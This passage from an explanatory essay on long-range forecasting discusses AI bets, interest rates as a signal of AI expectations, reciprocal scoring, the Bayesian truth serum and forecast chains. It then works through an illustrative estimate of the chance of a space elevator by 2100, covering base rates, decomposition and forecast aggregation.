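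AI has since passed easier versions of the test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people talk with GPT-4.5 and a human at the same time for five minutes. When the researchers told the model to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports on 36 games in Finland, where researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. Judges identified the machine correctly 17 times and wrongly 16 times, and were undecided three times. Neither experiment used the two-hour interviews that the bet requires, and the bet appears to be still open.

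In September 2025, the 524 forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance. Two months earlier, Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60%. Manifold's traders were forecasting an announcement by the foundation. Even with a committee and several pages of rules, they had to consider whether the foundation would hold the test properly and on time, as well as whether an AI could pass it.

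Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a simpler arrangement, in which Karnofsky wins $5,000 if certain kinds of dramatic economic change occur by the end of 2044, and Caplan decides whether they have. This takes little effort or time, but it depends on Caplan being willing to rule against himself, and it couldn't continue after his death.

### Interest rates as a forecast

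Hardly anyone bets on what will happen by 2100, but investors trade trillions of dollars of bonds that will mature decades from now. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that interest rates therefore reflect what investors expect from AI. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and those who expect it to kill them also have little reason to save. Either expectation makes savings scarcer, which raises real interest rates.

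A simple textbook version of the argument is

*r* ≈ ρ + θ*g* + *m*

where ρ measures people's impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption, θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and *m* is the yearly chance of extinction. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1, growth is 2% and nobody expects extinction, the real rate is 3%. If people expect growth of 10% instead, the rate rises to 11%. It also rises to 11% if growth stays at 2% but they see an 8% chance of extinction each year. Even if the theory is right, then, a high interest rate can't tell us whether investors expect a utopia or a disaster.

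In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it. AI has since beaten most forecasts, which makes the second possibility more plausible.

Other economists doubt that AI would have to raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mainly brought new goods that nobody can buy yet, such as much longer lives, people might save more to afford them. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In that model, AI can automate most human labour. Workers who fear for their wages might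 well want safe savings, even at a low interest rate.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) uses a different model and gets the opposite result. In this model, people compete for wealth because those who own more when transformative AI arrives receive more of the AI labour, and this competition affects interest rates before the AI arrives. Once it has arrived and growth reaches 30%, the interest rate settles at about 35%. So the same expectation about AI can imply a rate near zero or one far above today's, depending on the model.

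The bond market's reactions to AI news are inconclusive. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) describes a study by Andrews and Farboodi whose results implied that a set of model releases in 2023 and 2024 had lowered long-term US bond yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points. On Chow and colleagues' theory, this would mean that investors had come to expect less from AI, or to fear it less. But yields rose by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Including those releases makes the total effect hard to distinguish from zero.

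It is also unclear whether people act on such beliefs. Caplan writes that he has never met anyone worried about AI doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years. They may be saving for the futures in which they survive, the only ones where savings matter. That would be sensible, but interest rates would then not reflect their fears.

### Predicting other forecasters

*Reciprocal scoring* replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. Two groups of skilled forecasters answer the same question without talking to each other, and the organisers reward each person for coming close to the other group's median. The rewards can be paid within days, even for a question about 2100. If a forecaster expects the other group to work hard and get close to the truth, their best guess about its median is also their best guess about the event.

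Ezra Karger, Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and a colleague tested the method in 2021 on questions whose answers soon became known. Forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as forecasters rewarded for matching the outcome. The researchers then used it to estimate how many people would die of COVID-19 under different policies, a question that never gets a full answer because a country can follow only one policy at a time. The XPT later used the same idea for its long-range questions.

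The test shows that reciprocal scoring can make people work as hard as ordinary scoring does. It doesn't show that they will be right about the distant future, and the method fails if both groups share an error. For example, the superforecasters' median probability that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025 was 2.3%, and AI did win it. If the organisers had scored forecasts by their squared distance from that median instead of from the outcome, a dissenter who said 50% would have scored worse than someone who said 2.3%, despite being closer to the outcome.

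| Forecast | Penalty against the outcome | Penalty against the superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.95 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.23 |

The dissenter would have made a much better forecast but received a worse reciprocal score. If they had known this in advance, they would have scored best by hiding their opinion and answering 2.3%. Forecasters can also converge on a well-known number, such as one of Toby Ord's estimates, just because they expect everyone else to know it.

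The *Bayesian truth serum*, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, gives dissenters a better chance. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. They earn points for predicting well, and for choosing an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. This second part of the score is

log(actual share who gave the answer / average predicted share)

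where the average is a geometric mean. In an invented survey, people say whether the chance of a space elevator by 2100 is at least 10%.

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 30% | 20% | +0.41 |
| Less than 10% | 70% | 80% | −0.13 |

The minority gets the better score. This encourages honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes in the space elevator will usually expect more believers than a sceptic would, and so will expect "at least 10%" to be more common than the group predicts. Prelec proved that answering honestly is the best strategy if everyone else is honest, the group is large, and its members start from the same assumptions and differ only in what they have learned since.

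In 2012 Prelec and two colleagues tried the method on more than 2,000 psychologists, asking about dubious research practices. Those who were told that truthful answers would earn more money for charity admitted to more of them. Psychologists know what they did, so an honest confession is accurate, but an honest opinion about 2100 can still be wrong. If everybody has relied on the same mistaken book, the truth serum will reward them for repeating it sincerely. It can also reward belief in a conspiracy theory if that belief is more common than people expect.

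### Chains of forecasts

Organisers could instead divide the 74 years into short steps. Forecasters in 2026 would predict the 2030 forecast for 2100, forecasters in 2030 would predict the 2034 forecast, and so on until the last group predicts the event itself. Each group would get its score within four years.

In theory this works because a consistent forecaster's estimate today equals the average of the estimates they expect to give later. If each group predicts the next group's forecast honestly and well, the first group's forecast is also a forecast of the event.

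Metaculus' forecast for a sustainable human presence off Earth fell from 58% to 40% in 14 months. If a step had covered those months, someone who had predicted no change would have received a penalty of (0.58 − 0.40)² = 0.032, and someone who had predicted 45% would have received only 0.0025. But the second person might have done better by being right about space travel, or just by guessing which users would join the site.

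The same problem affects the whole chain. Early forecasters don't need to be right about 2100 if they can predict prevailing opinion in 2030, much as a shareholder can profit from a bubble by selling before it bursts. Only the last group is scored against the outcome, and earlier groups have a reason to forecast it honestly only if they trust every group in between. A chain to 2100 with four-year steps would have 19 links. If each had a 5% chance of breaking, perhaps because the platform closed, the chain would have only about a 38% chance of surviving. Nobody seems to have tested a chain that lasted for decades.

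### Conditional trees

A *conditional tree* uses events rather than opinions as its steps. It starts with an early event, like the cruxes in the follow-up to the XPT. Forecasters estimate the probability of that event, and the probability of the distant outcome if the event does or doesn't happen. Each answer can then branch into further questions. A Forecasting Research Institute project builds such trees from AI experts' forecasts to find the early events that would be most informative about AI risk.

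The institute used the following hypothetical forecasters to illustrate how informative the best early questions were in its study of sceptical and worried participants. Each chose a different early event.

| | Worried forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of the early event | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe if the early event happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
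| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |

The worried forecaster's event would be good news, perhaps a breakthrough in alignment, and the sceptic's would be bad news.

By 2030 the organisers could score the 20% forecast for the early event. Each forecaster would receive a Brier score of 0.64 if the event happened and 0.04 if it didn't. The worried forecaster would also have said in advance that the breakthrough should reduce their estimate from 25% to 6.2%. If it happened and they still said 25%, they would have to explain what had changed. This makes it harder for forecasters to treat all news as support for what they already believed.

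But nobody could score the 6.2% before 2100. A forecaster might predict every early event perfectly and still be wrong about what those events mean for the end of the century. The tree also grows quickly. With one yes-or-no question in each of seven decades, the last question needs a separate forecast for each of the 64 ways the first six could turn out. The whole tree has 127 forecasts, and only seven of them will be tested because only one sequence of outcomes will happen.

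## How would a careful forecaster arrive at a number for 2100?

Bets and scoring rules give people a reason to report what they believe, but forecasters still need a way to arrive at a probability. In this example, an invented forecaster estimates the probability of a working space elevator by 2100. All of the forecaster's inputs are illustrative, and only figures with a named source come from real forecasts or research.

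### Step 1: Write the question

Forecasting questions about space elevators differ in what they count. Manifold's *In what decade will we have space elevators* counts an elevator on any planet or moon, and the question's author confirmed that this includes our own Moon, where the cable could be much weaker. Manifold's *Will Earth have a Space Elevator before 2055?* is limited to the Earth but requires "regular operation" without defining "regular". Metaculus' *Will either a space elevator or a skyhook transport at least 10 metric tons* has a measurable threshold, but it also counts a skyhook, which never touches the ground.

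The forecaster borrows from all three and writes:

*By 31 December 2100, vehicles climbing a cable that runs from the Earth's surface to beyond geostationary orbit have carried at least 10 tonnes of payload, in total, to geostationary height. Skyhooks and elevators on other worlds don't count. An elevator that has since broken does.*

An elevator that carries only cargo would count under this wording, but not under Manifold's question about the Earth. Such choices affect the probability, so the forecaster has to make them before estimating anything.

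### Step 2: Look at similar attempts

A forecaster can start from how often comparable projects have succeeded. That usually gives a chance per year, which the forecaster has to convert into a chance over 74 years. If the yearly chance is *h* and never changes, the chance of at least one success by 2100 is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *h*)^74

because (1 − *h*)^74 is the chance of failing 74 years in a row.

| Chance per year | Chance by 2100 |
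|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7% |
| 0.5% | 31% |
| 1% | 52% |
| 2% | 78% |

In the other direction, 30% by 2100 means about 0.5% a year, and the 9% on AdamKosloff's Metaculus question means about 0.13%.

A constant rate is reasonable for something like a large volcanic eruption, but not for a space elevator. Nobody can make the cable yet, so the chance that an elevator opens next year is practically zero. If the chance stayed at zero for 34 years and was 1% a year for the remaining 40, the total chance by 2100 would be 33%, instead of the 52% that a constant 1% a year gives.

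Uncertainty about the rate also matters. Suppose the yearly chance is equally likely to be 2% or zero. The average yearly chance is 1%, but the chance by 2100 is only 39%, halfway between the 78% that a 2% yearly chance gives and zero.

An event that has never happened has an observed frequency of zero, but a forecast of zero would be far too confident. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After *n* years without a success, *Laplace's rule* gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) for the next year. Each further failure lowers the yearly chance, and the chance of a success within the next *t* years is *t*/(*n* + 1 + *t*).

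In 1960 the Soviet engineer Yuri Artsutanov described a space elevator built by lowering a cable from orbit. If each of the 66 years since then counts as a failure, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 52% chance that one will be built by 2100.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, explains why such results are too high. Before anyone has tried to build a technology, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years, but ambitious engineering projects hardly ever succeed that quickly.

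The answer also depends on what counts as one attempt. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquake for a decade. If the decade is one trial, the chance of an earthquake in the next decade is 33%. If it is ten yearly trials, the chance is 48%. They recommend a formula that gives the same answer in any unit of time. After *T* years without an event, the chance of none in the next *t* years is

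1 / (1 + *t*/*T*)

For the elevator, this gives a 53% chance of success, so it doesn't solve Davidson's problem. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule, like Laplace's, gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

Davidson replaces the 50% with a lower *first-trial probability*, which the forecaster chooses by looking at similar projects. He calls the result a semi-informative prior, because it uses a little information about the subject but not much. If the first-trial probability is 1/*N* and *n* trials have failed, the chance of success on the next trial is

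1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

The number *v* determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. Starting from 1 in 100, a hundred failures reduce it to 1 in 200 if *v* is 1, but only to 1 in 110 if *v* is 10. Davidson prefers values between 0.5 and 1.

Davidson applied the method to artificial general intelligence, but several of his comparison classes could include a space elevator. He lists 11 ambitious technologies that scientists set out to develop, and the median took 75 years. Because the list contains only successes, he assumes a 25% chance within a century for his conservative estimate, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1 in 300. Another class is famous mathematical conjectures, though proving a theorem isn't much like building a space elevator. About 1 in 170 of these conjectures is resolved each year.

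The forecaster sets *v* to 1, counts each year as a trial, and tries three starting dates: 1895, when the Russian scientist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky imagined a tower of the necessary height; 1960, when Artsutanov proposed his cable; and 2003, when Edwards's book appeared.

| Start of the count | Laplace's rule (first trial 1 in 2) | First trial 1 in 100 | First trial 1 in 300 | First trial 1 in 1,000 |
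|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1895 | 36% | 24% | 15% | 6% |
| 1960 | 52% | 31% | 17% | 6% |
| 2003 | 76% | 38% | 19% | 7% |

The starting date matters a great deal under Laplace's rule but hardly at all in the last column, because someone who expected a project to take a thousand years learns little from 23 or even 131 years of failure.

Davidson also checks whether a first-trial probability would be plausible if it applied to several technologies. He supposes that scientists were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020, and expects that, on average, fewer than 0.5 of them would arrive within ten years. If each had a 1 in 100 chance per year, the average would be about one. The forecaster therefore drops the 1 in 100 column, which leaves a range of 6% to 19%.

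Even this may be too high, because few people work on space elevators full time and little work gets done each year. Davidson tried counting researchers' work and computing power instead of years, which raised his estimates for AI by a factor of two to four because both were growing quickly. The same method would probably lower estimates for elevators.

Yearly and cumulative figures are easy to confuse. Davidson calculated a 4% chance by 2036 from a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, or 0.3%, but Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to the method, gives 4% as his preferred first-trial probability.

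Davidson's final estimate in 2021 was a 20% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2100, with a range of 5% to 35%. In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the LEAP panel gave an 80% probability on a similar question. Davidson had said that his method ignored how close AI researchers were and how quickly they were progressing, which turned out to be the most important evidence. The forecaster therefore also has to examine how close the elevator is and how quickly work on it is progressing.

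### Step 3: Break the event into steps

An elevator needs a strong enough cable material, somebody willing to pay, and enough time to build it. The forecaster's illustrative estimates are:

- 30% that someone can manufacture the material in time
- 30% that someone funds an elevator, given the material
- 50% that builders finish by 2100, given the material and the funding

The product is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 4.5%.

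This product is right only if there is no other way to get a space elevator. Suppose the forecaster considered only carbon nanotubes when estimating the 30% for material. In the other 70% of cases, a different material might still lead to an elevator 2% of the time. This adds 0.7 × 0.02 = 1.4 percentage points, raising the total from 4.5% to 5.9%. Leaving out a route can only make the product too low, and a forecaster who lists many obstacles has many chances to overlook a way around one.

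Overconfidence can raise or lower the result. An engineer who has spent a career on nanotubes might put the chance of a suitable material at 90%, which raises the product to 13.5%. An economist who can't imagine anyone paying might put the chance of funding at 5%, which lowers it to 0.75%.

Dividing a project into stages also changes when success is likely. Davidson compared his simple model of AI with one in which researchers had to complete several stages in order. The chance of success in any one year started much lower in the staged model, but after a few decades the two models' estimates were within a factor of two of each other. The exact number of stages may therefore matter less for a deadline 74 years away than for 2035.

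### Step 4: Ask what AI would change

The forecaster now considers whether AI will speed up engineering so much that by 2060 large projects take less than half as long as they do today. For illustration, the forecaster assigns a 60% chance to this speedup, a 15% chance to a space elevator if it happens, and a 1% chance to one if it doesn't.

0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 9.4%

About 96% of the total comes from the case with fast AI-driven engineering. The forecaster changes one input at a time to see which ones matter.

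| Change | Chance of an elevator by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 9.4% |
| 3% without the speed-up, instead of 1% | 10.2% |
| 90% chance of the speed-up, instead of 60% | 13.6% |
| 3% with the speed-up, instead of 15% | 2.2% |
| 30% with the speed-up, instead of 15% | 18.4% |

Tripling the estimated chance of a space elevator without an AI speed-up barely changes the final forecast. The forecast depends most on how likely very capable AI is to lead to an elevator, and the forecaster has the least evidence about that. AI might invent the cable, but it might also make rockets so cheap that nobody wants an elevator.

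Users discussing Manifold's *Will Earth have a Space Elevator before 2065?* made the same assumption about AI. One asked who expected an elevator as early as 2035. Another imagined superintelligent AI discovering new materials in 2028 and a self-copying factory making the cable on an asteroid, which then moves into Earth orbit. They added that this timeline wasn't realistic. The first user wondered whether everyone betting on 2035 agreed that it would take artificial general intelligence.

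The 9.4% is about twice the 4.5% from step 3, so the forecaster estimates the three steps separately for each case to find out why.

| | Material | Funding, given material | Completion, given both | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up engineering | 50% | 50% | 60% | 15% |
| It doesn't | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1% |

Averaging each column with weights of 60% and 40% gives 34%, 38% and 56%, which multiply to 7.2%. The funding average is too low because it doesn't account for the cable material already existing. If the material exists, there is an 88% chance that AI sped up engineering, which would also make funding and completion more likely. The correct figures are 34%, 46% and 59%, whose unrounded values multiply to 9.4%.

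The forecaster made this mistake in step 3 by estimating the chance of funding in today's world rather than in one where the material already exists. The original 30% estimate for the material was also a little low.

### Step 5: Combine it with other people's forecasts

The forecaster asks three other people, who say 1%, 5% and 40%. Averaging usually reduces error, but there are several kinds of average. The mean is 15.3% and the median is 5%. The third option is the *geometric mean of odds*. It converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the three odds, takes the cube root and converts the result back:

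(1/99 × 1/19 × 2/3)^(1/3) ≈ 0.071, which is a probability of 6.6%

The three methods respond differently to an extreme answer. The table shows what happens if the most sceptical person says one in a billion instead of 1%.

| Method | Forecasts of 1%, 5% and 40% | Forecasts of one in a billion, 5% and 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.6% | 0.03% |

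The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that a single unreliable person can move the geometric mean of odds as far as they like. It also gives an example in which exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. The arithmetic mean is one-third for every outcome, but the geometric mean of odds gives 32.5%, so the three probabilities add up to only 97.5%. The arithmetic mean is exactly right when one of several experts or models is well calibrated, the others add nothing, and nobody knows which one is well calibrated.

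A commenter replied with the example of a lottery in which nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and a tenth puts it at 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make a cheap ticket seem worth buying, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. But the person who disagrees is sometimes right. Another commenter described a case that could produce the same ten numbers, in which people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine treat the sequence as random and give tiny odds, while the tenth has looked it up and found it in every variant of the virus that causes COVID-19.

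The median also limits the effect of extreme answers, but with three people it is just the middle answer, no matter how far away the other two are. Another commenter says that both the median and the geometric mean of odds have consistently outperformed the mean on yes-or-no questions at Metaculus.

The best way to combine the three estimates for the elevator depends on why the people disagree. If the person who said 40% assumes that AI will transform engineering and the person who said 1% assumes that it won't, the forecaster should average their answers, weighting each by the probability of its assumption, as in step 4. If all three have seen the same evidence but interpret it differently, the geometric mean is more attractive. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) shows that the geometric mean is exact for two people who report the same evidence.

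If the people whose estimates were combined have different evidence, the forecaster could extremise the result, which means moving it further from 50%. Raising the combined odds to the power of 1.5 would move the forecast from 6.6% to 1.8%. But this makes sense only if everyone started from 50%. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) explains that adding up people's log-odds without subtracting their shared starting point counts that starting point twice.

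Suppose two people start from 10%, find independent evidence for an event, and each arrive at 25%. Each person's evidence triples the odds, so the combined evidence should triple them twice, from 1:9 to 1:1, or 50%. Moving their 25% further from 50% would lower the estimate when it should rise. Similarly, if the three people had all started from 2% for the elevator, extremising by the same factor would raise their combined 6.6% to about 12%.

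*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions, a forecaster who knows the starting point can do much better by extremising than by averaging. The careful forecaster decides not to extremise, because nobody knows what starting point people use for 2100 and there is less to gain at low probabilities. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that, in tests of an AI system, extremising improved Brier scores most for forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%.

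### Step 6: Check the number and report it

The forecaster now has estimates of 6–19% from similar projects, 9.4% from combining the cases with and without faster engineering, and 5–15% from other people. The forecaster settles on 9%. Metaculus has the same figure, but the match does not confirm the estimate, because the inputs here are invented.

A forecast for 2100 implies something about earlier dates, so the forecaster writes those down too.

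| Deadline | Chance of an elevator by then | Implied chance per year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 1% | 0.04% |
| 2075 | 4% | 0.12% |
| 2100 | 9% | 0.21% |

The probabilities rise with the deadline, as they must, and the yearly chance starts close to zero. Manifold's prices were less consistent. Traders there once gave a space elevator an 11% chance before 2055, 28% before 2060 and 26% before 2065. Those prices imply that if nobody had built one by 2055, the chance would be about 19% in the next five years and negative in the five after that. Traders also gave 46% for 2075, which contradicts Metaculus' 9% for 2100.

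The forecaster can also check the estimate against related events. An elevator can't be more likely than a material to build it from, and the forecaster's estimate for the elevator doesn't exceed the 34% they gave the material. Metaculus had a 4% forecast for an elevator or a skyhook carrying 10 tonnes before 2046. Someone who gives an elevator 1% by 2050 can accept that forecast only if they give skyhooks at least 3%.

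The forecaster reports "about 9%, and between 2% and 20% with other inputs I find reasonable". The range shows how much the estimate depends on judgment. It doesn't mean that a true probability has, say, a 90% chance of lying between those limits.

The forecaster should also report what would change the forecast. Suppose they would raise it from 9% to 25% if someone made a kilometre of cable at half the strength of a single nanotube by 2035, and they give this a 20% chance. To be consistent, they must plan to lower it to 5% if no one does, because 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 5% = 9%.

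### Is it still guesswork?

Some critics would say that arithmetic can't turn these guesses into knowledge. In 1937 the economist John Maynard Keynes argued that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of some future events, such as when a new invention would become obsolete. Policy analysts now use the term *deep uncertainty* for cases where people can't agree on how the world works, how likely different outcomes are, or how to value them. The elevator fits this description well, and Luu's complaint that a long calculation can hide a guess applies to forecasting it too.

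A forecaster can also adjust the inputs until the answer looks right. Davidson says he sometimes did this, using his judgment about the final probability to limit the inputs. He set the weights in his model by intuition and didn't think any digit after the first was meaningful, so by his standard the forecaster should round 9.4% to 9%.

Bostrom gives the usual reply, that others can criticise assumptions only if people state them. Here, writing out the steps exposed an error in the chance of funding and showed that the forecast depends mainly on what AI could do for engineering. Someone who disagrees about AI can replace the 15% and recalculate without rejecting the rest.

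Sarma and colleagues accept much of the objection as it applies to AI. They advise governments to use forecasts to organise scenarios, not as precise estimates to optimise around. They point out that military planners prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without first agreeing on the odds. They also want forecasters to ask conditional questions, because a government that knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether its own actions would change that chance.

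This is good advice, but governments still need probabilities, because they can't prepare for every plausible scenario and have to judge which ones to spend money on. For the elevator, a small grant for research on stronger cables might be worthwhile whether the chance is 2% or 20%. Keeping land on the equator free for a ground station until 2100 might make sense only at 20%, and none of the six steps can establish which figure is closer.
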